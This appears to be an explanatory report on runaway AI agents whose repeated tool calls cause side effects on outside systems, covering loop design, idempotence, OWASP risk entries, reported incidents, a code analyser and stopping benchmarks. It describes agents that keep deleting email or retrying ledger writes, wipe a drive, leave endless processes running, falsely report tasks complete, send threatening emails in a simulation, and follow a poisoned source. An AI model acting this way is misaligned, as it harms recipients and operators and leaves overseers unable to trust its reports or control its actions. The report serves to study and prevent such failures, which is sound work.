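# Repeated side effects of runaway AI agents on external systems

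## What is a runaway agent with write access?

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop so that it can take actions. A runaway agent keeps acting after its task is done, has become impossible, or should have been handed to a person. A runaway agent that can only read mostly wastes its operator's money, but one with write access can also change things outside itself, such as files, customer records, servers and messages. Each extra turn of the loop may make another change.

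Summer Yue, a safety lead at Meta, had to try to stop OpenClaw when it began deleting email in bulk, according to the security vendor Penligent, which cites an article in Krebs on Security. OpenClaw is an open-source program that connects a language model to a person's email, files and chat accounts. Deleting one email is ordinary for a mail assistant, but this was an emergency because the deletions continued.

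### The agent loop

Suppose a company asks an agent to tell the customer on support ticket 4312 that the refund has gone through, then close the ticket. The agent works in turns.

1. The model receives the task, a list of the tools it may use and a record of everything that has happened so far. It outputs text.
2. Part of that text may be a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and fills in its details: post this comment on ticket 4312. Nothing outside has changed yet.
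3. The harness, which is the conventional software around the model, reads the tool call and carries it out with credentials that the operator (the person or organisation running the agent) has supplied. Now the comment is on the ticket. A change of this sort, left in a system outside the loop, is a side effect.
4. The harness takes whatever came back, perhaps a confirmation, perhaps an error, perhaps nothing at all before the time ran out, and adds it to the record.
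5. The model receives the longer record and outputs text again. If there is another tool call in it, the cycle returns to step 2. If there is none, the harness normally treats the job as finished.

Only step 3 interacts with the outside world, so the harness can always refuse a call, whatever the model has written. But the loop normally ends at step 5, and whether it does depends entirely on the model's output. A harness can add a bound, which is a limit that holds regardless of that output. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists maximum turns, timeouts, retry limits, budgets and recursion limits as examples.

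They also give an example of a loop with no cap on tool calls and no timeout, from an open-source project called bisheng. Its code keeps calling the model as long as the model's reply carries a status that requests a tool call. Each time the model requests a web search, the code appends two more messages to the history and sends the whole history back. The loop ends if the model stops requesting tools.

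A person doesn't have to start each run, either. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks interacting with OpenClaw agents that had email accounts, chat and a command line. By default, OpenClaw wakes an agent every 30 minutes to go through a checklist, and it can also run tasks on a schedule. A run that ends may therefore begin again half an hour later with the same instructions. However, the scheduled tasks often failed to fire, and the agents, which ran on models from early 2026, tended to ask their owners for detailed instructions even after being told to work on their own. Broad access alone did not make the agents run away, though the researchers did record cases of loops and uncontrolled resource use.

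### Four kinds of operation

How much an extra turn matters depends on what the agent does in it. Tool operations fall roughly into four kinds.

| Kind | Example | Second time | Hundredth time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | Look up a ticket | Nothing changes | Nothing changes, but the service has had to answer 100 requests |
| Idempotent write | Set a ticket's status to "closed" | It was closed already | Still closed |
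| Additive write | Post a comment; charge a card $20 | Two comments; $40 | 100 comments; $2,000 |
| Destructive write | Delete a storage volume | Same volume: an error. Another volume: a second loss | Same volume: still one loss. A new one each time: 100 losses |

In mathematics and computing, an operation is *idempotent* if doing it many times has the same effect as doing it once. Jena writes in a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, the body that publishes internet standards, that it does not matter if the operation runs once "or 10s of times over".

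HTTP, the protocol that browsers and most online services use, has long had formal versions of these distinctions. Every HTTP request has a method, such as GET to fetch something or POST to submit something. The current standard, RFC 9110 (Fielding, Nottingham and Reschke, eds., 2022), defines a method as *safe* if it is essentially read-only, meaning that the client neither requests nor expects any change of state on the server. A method is *idempotent* if the intended effect of several identical requests is the same as the effect of one.

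GET, HEAD and OPTIONS are safe. According to MDN's *Safe (HTTP Methods)*, every safe method is idempotent, but PUT, which replaces a record, and DELETE are idempotent without being safe. MDN's *Idempotent* explains that POST and PATCH are not guaranteed to be idempotent. Additive writes usually use POST. A service can make an additive write behave like an idempotent one if the client attaches an idempotency key, a label that lets the service recognise a repeat.

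Deletion counts as idempotent. REST API Tutorial, a guide for programmers, explains that the first DELETE removes the item and the second usually gets a "404 Not Found" reply, but the server is in the same state after both. Idempotence only means that repeating the request changes nothing further, so the first request can still delete an item that someone wanted to keep.

These definitions suit conventional software better than agents because they apply to *identical* requests. A conventional program that retries will typically send the same request again, but a model writes each tool call afresh, so its second comment may be worded differently from its first, and its second deletion may name a different volume. When an agent deletes email in bulk, each call removes a different message, so the idempotence of each call does not prevent any of the deletions. Idempotent writes can also undo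 one another. An agent that closes a ticket, reopens it and closes it again performs three idempotent operations, but the ticket's history still shows three changes.

The definitions also cover only the *intended* effect. MDN notes that a server may log a request or update its statistics even when the method is safe. If a ticket system emails the customer whenever anyone saves a ticket, setting the status to "closed" a hundred times leaves one closed ticket and a hundred emails. Under the HTTP standard, reasonable use of a safe method is not expected to place an unusual burden on the server, but a loop that looks up the same ticket all night is hardly reasonable use.

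A single tool can perform all four kinds of operation. The agents in the study by Shapira and colleagues, for example, had unrestricted use of a command line, in some cases with administrator rights. An operator could learn very little from that tool's name about what a hundred calls to it might do.

### When long work becomes running away

The number of turns doesn't determine whether an agent has run away. One agent that Shapira and colleagues studied spent several hours setting up an email service. It researched providers, found command-line tools, discovered that some of its assumptions were wrong and worked through fixes. The loop was long and included many failures, but it was exactly what the owner wanted. Ordinary code often loops for good reasons too, so Hou and colleagues designed their program for finding dangerous loops in agent code to discard harmless patterns, such as fetching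 a long list page by page.

The test is whether the agent still has a task of its own that the next action could serve. On ticket 4312, this can fail in different ways. The task may be done, with the comment posted and the ticket closed, but the model outputs another comment. The task may have become impossible because someone has deleted the ticket, so every attempt returns an error. Or the task may no longer belong to the agent, because the customer disputes the amount and company policy reserves disputes for staff, but the agent keeps replying.

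That last case is probably the hardest for an agent to catch from inside the loop. Shapira and colleagues judged their agents to be at level 2 on Reuth Mirsky's scale of autonomy, which runs from 0 to 5. An agent at level 2 can carry out well-defined sub-tasks alone. At level 3 it can also recognise that a situation exceeds its competence and hand control to a person. The agents weren't reliable about the first case either, and several reported tasks as complete when the state of the system showed they were not. Those errors lead to stopping too early, but they make it hard to trust a model's own account of whether any work remains.

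A runaway agent also differs from an agent that does serious damage in a single action. Adversa AI's *OWASP ASI02*, a security vendor's guide, reports that in December 2025 a developer asked Google's AI coding assistant to clear a project's cache and it deleted the entire D: drive. A limit on repetition would not have helped, because the first action did all the damage. By contrast, if OpenClaw had stopped after one email, Yue would have lost only one email. A rough test is whether the harm grows with the number of turns. The test can mislead if one counts only tool calls, because an agent can write a short script that deletes 500 volumes and run it in a single call. Under the definition above, that is one harmful act with 500 effects, and a harness that counts turns would record it as one.

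The nearest formal definition in the research literature is narrower. Hou and colleagues define an *infinite agentic loop* as a failure in which a "feedback path repeatedly triggers costly or state-growing actions without an effective stopping bound". In a feedback path, the result of one step leads to the next, for example from model to tool and back to the model. "State-growing" actions add to data that piles up from turn to turn, such as the message history in bisheng. They name four consequences: exhausted budgets, denial of service at the model, growth of the context (the text the model has to process each turn) and "repeated external side effects". This report is about the fourth, but their tally of 68 confirmed failures lists only one effect on outside services separately, exhausted rate limits, which occurred in five.

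An infinite agentic loop is a property of code that one can find before the program runs, while running away is something an agent does on a particular occasion. Either can occur without the other. Code without a bound may behave well for years because the model always happens to stop, and an agent with a strict limit of 50 turns has no infinite loop but can still send 49 unwanted emails. Hou and colleagues deliberately leave out loops that make no progress if the code alone doesn't reveal the problem, which excludes many cases like the 50-turn agent.

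### Where OWASP puts the problem

OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit that publishes ranked lists of software security risks. Its list for applications built on language models has no entry specifically for runaway agents, but two entries are closely related. In the edition released in August (OWASP, 2026), *unbounded consumption* rose from tenth place in 2025 to sixth, and *excessive agency* rose from sixth to third.

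Those ranks mostly measure professional opinion. ReversingLabs reports that a vote among practitioners carries three-quarters of the weight, and the other quarter comes from 7,714 recorded incidents, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) reports that the vote and the incidents agree well for excessive agency. Neither entry's rise shows how often agents repeat writes.

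OWASP's "unbounded consumption" category covers a runaway agent's loop, but much less of what the loop does to other people's systems. *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* defined the risk by "excessive and uncontrolled inferences", where an inference is one run of the model to produce output. It listed the harms as denial of service, financial loss, theft of the model and degraded service. The core definition in 2026 is much the same, judging by Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. The emphasis has moved to what Invicti calls cost asymmetry, in which an attacker spends almost nothing and the victim pays for a great deal of computation. Agents can multiply that computation because one request to an agent can trigger many downstream operations, as the security firm Citadelo's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) explains. The entry therefore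 calls for circuit breakers that limit loops and recursion.

A demonstration of one of OWASP's scenarios also focuses on cost. SC Media reports that the security company Forcepoint fed a simulated research agent a poisoned source that kept suggesting further topics. Without limits, the agent made 500 tool calls, the cap set for the demonstration, at a simulated cost of $10. With limits, it made one call, at a simulated cost of $0.02. The tool was a simulated lookup, so the agent only read data. If each call had posted a comment instead, the agent would have posted 500 comments, a more serious problem than the $10 cost.

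Some practitioners interpret the category more broadly. Eilon Cohen of Pillar Security told ReversingLabs that an agent caught in a loop, with or without an attacker, can drain quotas at outside software services and degrade service for everyone else. This interpretation covers flooding and resource exhaustion, but not duplicate charges or repeated messages, which may use hardly any resources.

Excessive agency covers those effects better. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* concerned damaging actions that follow from unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated model output, "regardless of what is causing the LLM to malfunction", so it included accidents as well as attacks. The 2026 entry keeps that scope and still lists too much functionality, too many permissions and too much autonomy as the causes. However, it focuses on what an agent can do, and much less on how often the agent does it. Citadelo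 gives the example of an email-summarising tool that can also send email, where removing the ability to send solves the problem. The agent on ticket 4312 needs to post comments, and its hundredth comment uses the same permission as its first, so only excessive autonomy still applies.

In December 2025, OWASP (2025) published a separate list for cases where the model is an actor and not just a component, and Invicti notes that both entries now refer readers to it. The second entry on that list is *tool misuse*, where agents use legitimate tools destructively. Galileo's *OWASP ASI02* traces the entry to several threats in OWASP's companion catalogue, among them "resource overload", which includes loop amplification and runaway use of outside interfaces, so the loop and the tool now appear under one heading. Among other controls, OWASP recommends a maximum rate for each tool, which, unlike a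 spending cap, limits how fast an agent can act on the external system.

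## How do repeated side effects differ from wasted compute?

Every runaway agent wastes compute, and one with write access may also leave side effects. The compute bill is a poor indicator of how many side effects it left.

### Eleven notices instead of one

Suppose a company asks an agent to email a notice to 1,000 people and make sure it has gone out. The agent sends the notice and then searches the Sent folder. Sent messages take 120 seconds to appear there, so the search finds nothing and the agent sends the notice again. Each turn takes 6 seconds and costs $0.03.

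The first send finishes after 6 seconds, so it appears in the folder at 126 seconds. By then the agent has taken 21 turns, sending on the odd ones and searching on the even ones. Its search on turn 22 finds the first notice, so it stops. It has used $0.66 of compute and sent 11 mailings, or 11,000 emails, of which 10,000 are surplus.

Now suppose the agent has only a read-only tool, and its job is to watch the folder until a colleague's notice appears. If it searches 22 times, the compute again costs $0.66, but nobody receives anything and there is nothing to clean up when it stops.

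In the sending version, each cycle of one send and one search takes 12 seconds. Ten cycles fit into the lag, so the agent sends ten surplus mailings to 1,000 recipients each, or 10,000 emails. The price of a turn doesn't affect this total. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change to the example | Turns | Compute | Surplus emails |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22 | $0.66 | 10,000 |
| A turn takes 3 seconds | 42 | $1.26 | 20,000 |
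| A turn costs $0.003 | 22 | $0.07 | 10,000 |
| The notice goes to 10 people | 22 | $0.66 | 100 |
| The tool only reads | 22 | $0.66 | 0 |

A model that was twice as fast and cost a tenth as much per turn would cut the bill to about $0.13 but double the number of surplus emails.

### Who bears the harm, and what is left of it

Wasted compute is normally the operator's loss. Albergotti (2026) describes a fairly pure case in *AI makes mistakes, too*. Albergotti, the technology editor of the news site Semafor, had asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to revive an old project, and the agent got into a loop, reviewing the same data over and over. It ran on a computer at home while Albergotti was travelling and not checking on it. The account automatically bought more credit $5 at a time, on some days more than 20 times. The total came to just under $500, and Albergotti mentions no other damage.

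The surplus notices cost the operator almost nothing, but they take up the recipients' time. If each recipient needs five seconds to recognise and delete a surplus copy, the 10,000 copies take nearly 14 hours. At $20 an hour that is about $280, more than 400 times what the extra turns cost. Each recipient loses less than a minute, so probably none of them will pursue it. They never chose to use an agent, and they cannot stop one.

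Stopping the loop ends both the spending and the sending, but it doesn't remove the emails already sent. The operator usually can't recall them, though other kinds of write are easier to reverse, and an apology would add a twelfth message. The duplicates also take time to appear. When the agent finishes, at 132 seconds, the Sent folder contains one notice, as expected. The other ten copies appear over the next two minutes, and by then the agent may have reported that it sent the notice once.

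A refund can fully make up for a wasted compute bill. OpenAI didn't refund Albergotti, but if it had, the only harm left would have been a bad morning. Some repeated writes are almost as easy to put right. If an agent charges a customer's card $20 a hundred times, the operator can return the extra $1,980 and perhaps cover any overdraft fees. Money works less well for the notices, because the operator would have to send 1,000 people about 28 cents each. And if an agent has deleted the only copy of someone's records, a payment may compensate the owner but won't bring the records back.

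### How the damage grows

The dollar cost of wasted compute can grow faster than the number of writes. Model providers generally charge by the amount of text, and the record the model receives gets longer every turn. If the record starts nearly empty and every turn adds the same amount, the tenth turn costs about ten times as much as the first, and a loop that runs twice as long costs about four times as much. The example uses a flat $0.03 on the assumption that the agent's instructions are much longer than anything 22 turns could add. In practice, this growth slows at some point because models can take in only so much text and many providers charge less for text the model has recently processed.

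The number of writes doesn't tend to accelerate in this way, since even additive writes only increase in proportion to the number of turns. But the harm can grow faster than the number of writes because of how other people and their software react. The second copy of a notice looks like a mistake. By the fifth, some recipients will have marked the sender as spam, and if enough of them do, a mail provider may block the company's address, which would also stop its invoices and password resets from arriving.

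Software also reacts to repeated emails. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 addresses belong to help desks whose systems open a ticket for every incoming email and send back an acknowledgement. The eleven mailings create 550 tickets, and staff at 50 other organisations have to close 500 duplicates. If each ticket triggers another job, such as a text message to whoever is on duty, that job runs 500 extra times. The company's own mailbox receives 550 acknowledgements, and if the agent also handles incoming mail, each one gives it something new to act on.

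A loop that only reads provokes much less. In Albergotti's case the response was another $5 payment.

### Two bills of about the same size

Two reported accidents cost nearly the same amount, but only one of them is known to have done any harm beyond the bill.

In the first, a company called GetOnStack ran four agents that worked together to help users research market data. One agent asked another for help, the second asked the first for clarification, and neither had any instruction or limit that would end the exchange. It lasted 11 days before anybody noticed. ZenML's *Production Deployment Challenges and Infrastructure Gaps for Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025) puts the total cost at $47,000 over four weeks. According to *The Agent That Spent $47K on Itself*, by the programmer Anhaia, Teja Kusireddy published the first account on Medium, and the news site Tech Startups picked it up in November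 2025.

That total may not be reliable. The weekly costs in the story are $127, $891, $6,240 and $18,400, which add up to $25,658 and leave more than $21,000 unexplained. ZenML also warns that the account promotes GetOnStack's own product, a platform for running agents safely. The loop itself is believable, and the steep weekly rise is roughly what one would expect if the agents kept sending each other an ever longer conversation.

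Afterwards, GetOnStack had a bill to pay, and its team spent six weeks building message queues, monitoring and cost controls. This infrastructure took about 3,500 lines of code and cost some $800 a month to run, even when no agents were running. Neither ZenML nor Anhaia mentions any damage to outsiders, and the repeated messages went only between the company's own agents.

The second accident comes from Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report by Google Cloud's security consultants. An accounting agent got into a loop and made more than 15,000 expensive API calls (requests from one program to another) in less than an hour. The calls cost about $50,000 and disrupted active business transactions, according to Help Net Security's summary of the case, *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (2026).

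According to *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026), the agent worked for a global financial-services provider, which Mandiant doesn't name, reconciling anomalies in the accounting ledger. It could read from and write to the internal billing databases. It came across a corrupted null value, which is a damaged version of the marker databases use for an empty entry, and the tool it called to format the record failed. The agent kept trying to force a correction instead of stopping or passing the record to a person.

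| | Research agents | Ledger agent |
|---|---|---|
| What repeated | Messages between two agents | Attempts to correct a ledger record |
| How long it lasted | 11 days | Under an hour |
| Reported cost | About $47,000 | About $50,000 |
| Average cost | At most $180 an hour | At least $50,000 an hour |
| Write access | None reported | Internal billing databases |
| Harm beyond the bill | None reported | Disruption to live transactions |

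Paying the second invoice does not fix a transaction that failed during that hour. Someone who saw only the two invoices would miss this harm and judge the accidents about equally serious.

It is less clear how the ledger agent caused the disruption. Churchill, whose company Workloft runs its own agents, blames the write access, and argues that an agent able only to propose corrections would have wasted some calls but couldn't have touched live data. That is plausible and a good reason to restrict access, but the number of calls could also explain the disruption. 15,000 calls in an hour is more than four every second, which could slow down a database or use up a shared quota even if every entry were correct. In a similar failure listed by GetOnStack, 1,000 agents queried one server at the same time and its response time went from half a second to 47 seconds, according to ZenML. If load caused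 the ledger disruption too, removing the agent's write access would have protected the records, but transactions would still have stalled.

### Which meter shows it

A spending meter would have revealed both of these loops to anyone watching it, but GetOnStack's team wasn't watching. Anhaia writes that the dashboard stayed green throughout and that the team learned of the problem from the monthly invoice. ZenML explains that ordinary monitoring checks whether a system is up and responding, so two agents that answer each other promptly all day look healthy.

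For the ledger agent, even a good dashboard would probably have been too slow. Churchill points out that a run that spends $50,000 in under an hour is over before a spending alert goes off. The harness has to check the budget before each paid call and refuse any call that would exceed it.

Anhaia suggests that a budget of $50 per conversation would have stopped the research agents in the first week. Such a budget also limits side effects reasonably well when every write comes with an expensive call. The ledger agent's calls cost about $3.30 each on average, so $50 would have stopped it after some 15 calls, very early in the damage. But the budget is close to useless when writes are cheap. An agent sending notices at $0.03 a turn could run for 1,666 turns before spending $50, which is enough for 833 mailings, or 833,000 emails.

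Counting the tool calls helps only a little. The notice agent's log contains 11 calls to the email tool, which doesn't look alarming for a job that involves 1,000 people, and a script could have reduced them to one. Only the mail provider's system shows that 11,000 emails were sent, and the operator may never look there. The second mailing leaves after 18 seconds, and any recipient who opens their inbox then can see that something has gone wrong, nearly two minutes before the agent finds its first notice. But recipients may well have no way to tell the operator, particularly if the notice came from a no-reply address.

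### When the bill is the bigger problem

Repeated writes aren't generally worse than wasted compute, and many are trivial. A colleague can delete ten duplicate comments on an internal ticket in a minute, and most people would prefer that to Albergotti's $500 loss. For a small company, $47,000 of wasted compute might equal somebody's salary, and it would be odd to consider that the milder accident just because the company lost its own money.

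Compute bills can also grow much larger than either accident suggests. Android Authority's *A company spent $500 million in one month* relays an Axios report that an unnamed company spent roughly $500 million on Claude, Anthropic's AI model, after failing to limit its employees' use. The spending apparently came from ordinary use by a great many people, not a runaway loop, so it doesn't show how much one agent could spend. But it does show how large a bill can become without a limit, and a bill that size would do more harm than almost any number of duplicate posts.

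A more practical objection to separating the two harms is that they often occur together. The ledger agent produced both within the same hour. A cap on spending or turns ends the loop and its writes, so an operator might reasonably treat the side effects as one more consequence of a loop that ran too long. That is probably good enough for agents whose calls are expensive. It fails for agents whose writes cost little or reach many people at once, because most of the damage is done before any sensible budget runs out. The notice agent, for example, had done all of its damage by the time it had spent 63 cents.

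Operators also have a stronger financial reason to prevent wasted compute than repeated side effects. An operator pays for wasted compute, so it will eventually act to stop it, as GetOnStack did. But if its agent sends 10,000 extra emails for 60 cents, the operator may never find out, and it has little financial reason to check unless the people affected can hold it responsible.

### Who answers to outsiders

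When an agent floods a service with requests, they arrive under the operator's credentials. Service terms commonly make the account holder responsible for what happens under the account, and they seldom make an exception for software that did something its owner didn't want. The service can therefore hold the operator to the terms without first working out why the agent looped, and it can also close the account. This does little for anyone else, because terms bind only the parties that accepted them. The 1,000 recipients have no agreement with the operator's email provider that would help them, so they would have to rely on the general law.

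In the United States, a California case set a fairly high bar for treating electronic messages as trespass. Ken Hamidi, a former employee of the chip maker Intel, emailed criticism of the company to its staff on six occasions over almost two years, reaching up to 35,000 addresses at a time. Intel sued for trespass to chattels, the civil wrong of interfering with someone else's movable property, in this case Intel's computers. In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), the Supreme Court of California decided in Hamidi's favour by four votes to three. The majority held that electronic messages are not a trespass of this kind unless they damage the computer system or impair its functioning. The time Intel's staff lost over the emails did not count as an injury to the computers.

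The surplus notices would very likely fail this test. Ten extra emails per mailbox don't impair a mail server, and the majority refused to count losses like the 14 hours people spend deleting them. An agent that sends so many requests that a service slows down or fails is more likely to meet the test, since the court distinguished Hamidi's emails from bulk mailings that had overburdened internet providers. But trespass to chattels also requires intentional interference, and the operator of a runaway agent can argue that nobody intended any. Negligence doesn't require intent, but courts are often reluctant to allow negligence claims when the only loss is financial. All of this concerns the law of one state, and courts elsewhere may decide differently.

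*Hamidi* is about what counts as harm, and a federal court has since considered who is acting when an agent uses somebody else's system. The AI company Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser with a built-in agent that can log in to a user's Amazon account and place orders. Amazon sued, and in March 2026 a judge temporarily barred the agent from Amazon's site after finding strong evidence that Perplexity had broken the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal anti-hacking law. On August 4 the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, lifted the ban. It reasoned that the users, not Perplexity, had "accessed" Amazon through the agent. According to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*, this was the first federal appeals court ruling on whether agents may use online platforms on their users' behalf. MediaPost's *Appeals Court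 Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left the ruling in place on September 10.

This reasoning would suggest that the operator who set a runaway agent to work is responsible for its actions, rather than the company that made the software, but it may not apply to such agents. According to Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot*, the court relied on the fact that Comet needs a user's direction before it will use Amazon. An agent that wakes itself every 30 minutes fits that description less well, even though a person once set the schedule. The ruling also settled only whether the temporary ban could stand, so Amazon can still argue its case in the lower court.

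The hacking law is also of little use to the victims of an accident. According to Engadget, Amazon would have to prove, among other things, intentional access without authorisation and a loss of at least $5,000 within a year. Even if a court agreed to add up the time that recipients of the eleven notices lost, that time would be worth about $280.

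## Why does an agent keep acting when it should stop?

An agent keeps acting after it should stop when the model keeps outputting tool calls and nothing in the harness blocks them. Researchers can look for a missing check by reading the harness's code, but they have to watch agents run to find out why the model keeps outputting calls.

### A loop that only the model can end

The loop in bisheng, the open-source project with no cap on tool calls, depends on the *finish reason*. This is a short status that a model provider attaches to each reply to show why the text ended.

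1. The code checks the finish reason. If there is none yet, or if it is "tool_calls", the loop continues. Any other value ends it.
2. The code calls the model and records the new finish reason.
3. A smaller loop goes through the tool calls in the reply. It adds each web search to the message history. If it meets a request for any other tool, it executes the command "break".
4. The code returns to step 1.

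Hou and colleagues explain that "break" exits only the inner loop. The finish reason is still "tool_calls", so the outer loop calls the model again. If the model's reply contained only one tool call, the message history hasn't changed, and the model receives the same input as before.

A turn limit can fail to stop an agent if it resets each time the agent restarts. Suppose a support agent may take at most 10 turns to post a comment to a customer, and a second model then reviews the comment. If the reviewer rejects it, the agent starts again with another 10 turns. After 30 rejections, the agent may have taken 300 turns and posted 30 comments without exceeding its limit. A separate cap of three runs would hold the total to 30 turns and, at one comment per run, three comments.

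Sometimes the code restarts a model that has already stopped. In an assistant published by NVIDIA, Hou and colleagues found a loop that runs until the model returns a tool call or usable text. If the reply is empty, the code adds the request "Respond with a real output" to the history and tries again, with no limit on attempts. LiteRAG, a smaller project, keeps asking a model for a plan until one passes its checks. When the code can't read a plan, it discards the error message and asks again, so if the model makes the same formatting mistake every time, the loop never ends.

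### How Hou and colleagues searched for missing bounds

Searching code for loop commands would miss many of these cases. Programmers often build agents with ready-made libraries called frameworks, which can create a loop when the programmer merely links two workflow steps or registers a tool. Hou and colleagues therefore wrote IAL-Scan, an analyser that models the behaviour of eight frameworks.

IAL-Scan first translates a project into a common description that records which parts call a model or a tool, which add to stored data, which decide whether to continue, and which might impose a limit. It then joins the parts into a graph and looks for *strongly connected components*, which are groups of points where every point can be reached from every other. Any loop must lie inside one of these groups.

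For each group, IAL-Scan identifies what controls whether the loop continues, such as a fixed count, the model's output, a tool's result or an error. It then checks whether a bound covers the whole repeating path. An exit that depends on the model's output doesn't count as a bound. A language model (GPT-5.5) then reviews the candidates and can discard some but not add any.

The researchers ran IAL-Scan on 6,549 agent projects from GitHub, about 33 million lines of Python. It found 340 possible failures in 264 projects, and GPT-5.5 narrowed these to 74. Two of the researchers reviewed the 74 by hand and confirmed 68 failures in 47 projects. The other six were loops with limits that were hard to spot, such as a framework's default maximum of three iterations.

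| Pattern | Confirmed failures |
|---|---|
| Retries without a bound | 17 |
| Tool-call loops without a bound | 16 |
| Conversations between agents without a turn limit | 14 |
| Workflow loops without an effective bound | 9 |
| Messages that re-enter the agent without a bound | 7 |
| Loops through runners, delegation or evaluators | 5 |

The 47 projects are about 0.7% of the sample, but this isn't the rate at which agents run away, because an unbounded loop may never run on in practice and IAL-Scan misses some. Hou and colleagues had a coding agent and a plain language model search the same 264 projects, and checking the extra alerts turned up seven failures that IAL-Scan had missed. The output of IAL-Scan's final filter also varies somewhat between runs. In three runs on the same candidates, GPT-5.5 kept 68, 64 and 60 of the confirmed failures.

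Nearly all the confirmed failures could harm the operator. The researchers judged that 65 of the 68 could run up API costs, and 65 could tie up the model so that it can't serve other requests. Only five could exhaust an outside tool's rate limit, the number of requests a service accepts in a given time. The researchers based these judgements on what the code would allow, not on records of what happened. The tally includes no other effect on outside services, so it is little help in estimating how often an unbounded loop contains a write.

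Source code also can't always show whether a repeated action achieves anything. Hou and colleagues admit that IAL-Scan handles custom schedulers and checks on the meaning of text poorly. An analyser also can't inspect instructions that an agent will receive later, or a program that the agent will write for itself.

### Loops that begin with a request

Shapira and colleagues saw both of these in their two weeks with OpenClaw agents. Their looping study began with a false alarm, when two agents seemed stuck replying to each other and their owner panicked and took one down. A user had actually been stepping in every few messages to keep the conversation going. The researchers then tried four times to produce a real loop through the chat service Discord.

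In the first attempt, a researcher who did not own the agent, Ash, asked it to look for recently changed files and keep checking until nothing had changed. Ash found one changed file, checked for about three minutes at growing intervals, reported that the files were stable and stopped. The request had a clear stopping condition, and Ash applied it sensibly.

The next request was for Ash to write the time of its last check into a file and also monitor that file, so every check would change the file. Ash wrote two small programs that looped endlessly, one to update the file and one to watch it, and announced "Setup Complete!" When the researcher asked what would happen with ten files, Ash correctly said this would waste resources and be hard to shut down later, but it left the two programs running and offered to build a larger version.

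A turn limit would not have helped here, because Ash's own loop had ended normally. Ash had left a side effect running endlessly on the owner's server.

The third attempt was a request that Ash compare notes with another agent, Flux. Flux began reading its own messages as if a second copy of itself had sent them, and posted its source code so that the two could compare. After about six minutes, Flux sorted out the confusion and ended the conversation.

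In the last attempt, the researcher told Ash and Flux to answer each other's posts, each time giving an opinion and asking something new. The exchange lasted at least nine days. The agents designed a coordination protocol that nobody had asked for, and Flux set up a scheduled job to check indefinitely for messages from Ash.

The relay used only about 60,000 tokens (the word fragments in which providers measure text) over nine days, or fewer than 300 an hour. At $10 per million tokens, that would have cost 60 cents, so a spending alert would be very unlikely to catch it.

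Ash and Flux may not have failed in the relay. They were told to answer every message and to include a question in every answer, with no end point, so stopping would have meant disobeying. The researchers also set out to cause a loop, and only two of their four attempts left something running. But a person could easily give such an instruction by accident, for example by telling two support agents to acknowledge every message they receive.

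### Finished work that the agent doesn't register

Many tasks have an end, but an agent can keep acting after reaching it. *Are We There Yet?* (2026) tested agents that operate desktop programs for blind users and had to output "done" when they finished. In one run, the agent added a new sheet to an Excel workbook, as the user wanted, but didn't output "done". It kept pressing the new-sheet control, and each press created another sheet.

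In that study, 410 of the 2,148 attempts that completed only part of a task (19.1%) had problems with stopping. This figure includes agents that stopped too early, so it doesn't measure how many kept acting when they should have stopped.

*Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) has a stricter category, *termination miss*, for runs in which the agent keeps reasoning or calling tools after giving its final answer. This is easy to check in a log, but it would not catch the Excel agent, which never gave a final answer. A checker would have to look at the workbook to catch that agent.

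Current models seem to stop too soon more often than they continue too long. *ICLWorld* (2026) includes robot tasks in which a run ends when the agent presses "Done", gives up, or reaches a step limit. For each of six models, at most 4% of failed runs reached the step limit. GPT-6 Astra gave up in 76% of its failed runs, while Claude Opus 5.5 wrongly declared the task complete in 56% of its failed runs. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026) found that when agents acting in a physical setting correctly reported success, they did so within about two steps of achieving it. Depending on the model, 65–88% of false reports of success came before the agent had made any progress.

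These results are reassuring about endless loops, but they come from settings where stopping was an explicit option. Making agents more careful about stopping may also make them more likely to continue after the work is done. *When May an Agent Stop?* (2026) tests a rule that lets an agent finish only if it has evidence that the task is complete. The rule produced properly supported completions in 97 of 132 runs, compared with 92 for the alternative. The study also counts cases of "clean false continuation", in which an agent continues after completing the work, and warns that reducing premature stopping involves a tradeoff. Its agents could make only three additional tool calls, which limited the damage an overcautious agent could do. Without such a limit, an agent that never finds satisfactory evidence would keep looking for it.

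Checking alone is fairly harmless, as when Ash did it for three minutes. Problems start when a failed check leads the agent to write again, as happened with the agent that sent eleven copies of a notice. Handling a write whose result the agent can't see is a large enough problem to need separate treatment.

### The vending machine

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gave models a simulated vending machine business to run. The agent started with $500, paid a $2 daily fee, ordered stock by email and set the prices. Each model had five runs of up to 2,000 messages. The best models in the test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini, are now old, but the transcripts show in unusual detail how a long run goes wrong.

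The problem typically started with a small mistake about timing. An email gave a delivery date, and the agent tried to restock that morning, before the goods arrived later in the day. It could have waited or checked again. In one run, however, Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its stock once, before the delivery, and concluded that the supplier had taken the money and sent nothing. It emailed the supplier every day threatening legal action, at first with 30 days' notice and later with one second's.

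Haiku had already reached its goal, but it acted on an old observation and never made a new one. More checking would have ended this loop.

In a run with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the harness kept the agent running after it had given what it called its final response. Sonnet failed to stock the machine, decided that the business had collapsed and sent emails announcing its closure. When the simulation continued to charge the $2 fee, Sonnet reported this to the FBI as a financial crime. It gave its "final response" at message 391, but the harness answered any reply that contained no tool call with "Continue on your mission by using your tools", and the run continued until message 1,076.

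The same instruction to continue helped another run recover, so a harness that always let the model quit would end some runs too early. Gemini 2.0 Flash declared at message 245 that its business had failed. More than 800 messages later, it noticed the date on a delivery email, restocked the machine and made some sales. The instruction is the same whether the model has given up too early or has good reason to stop.

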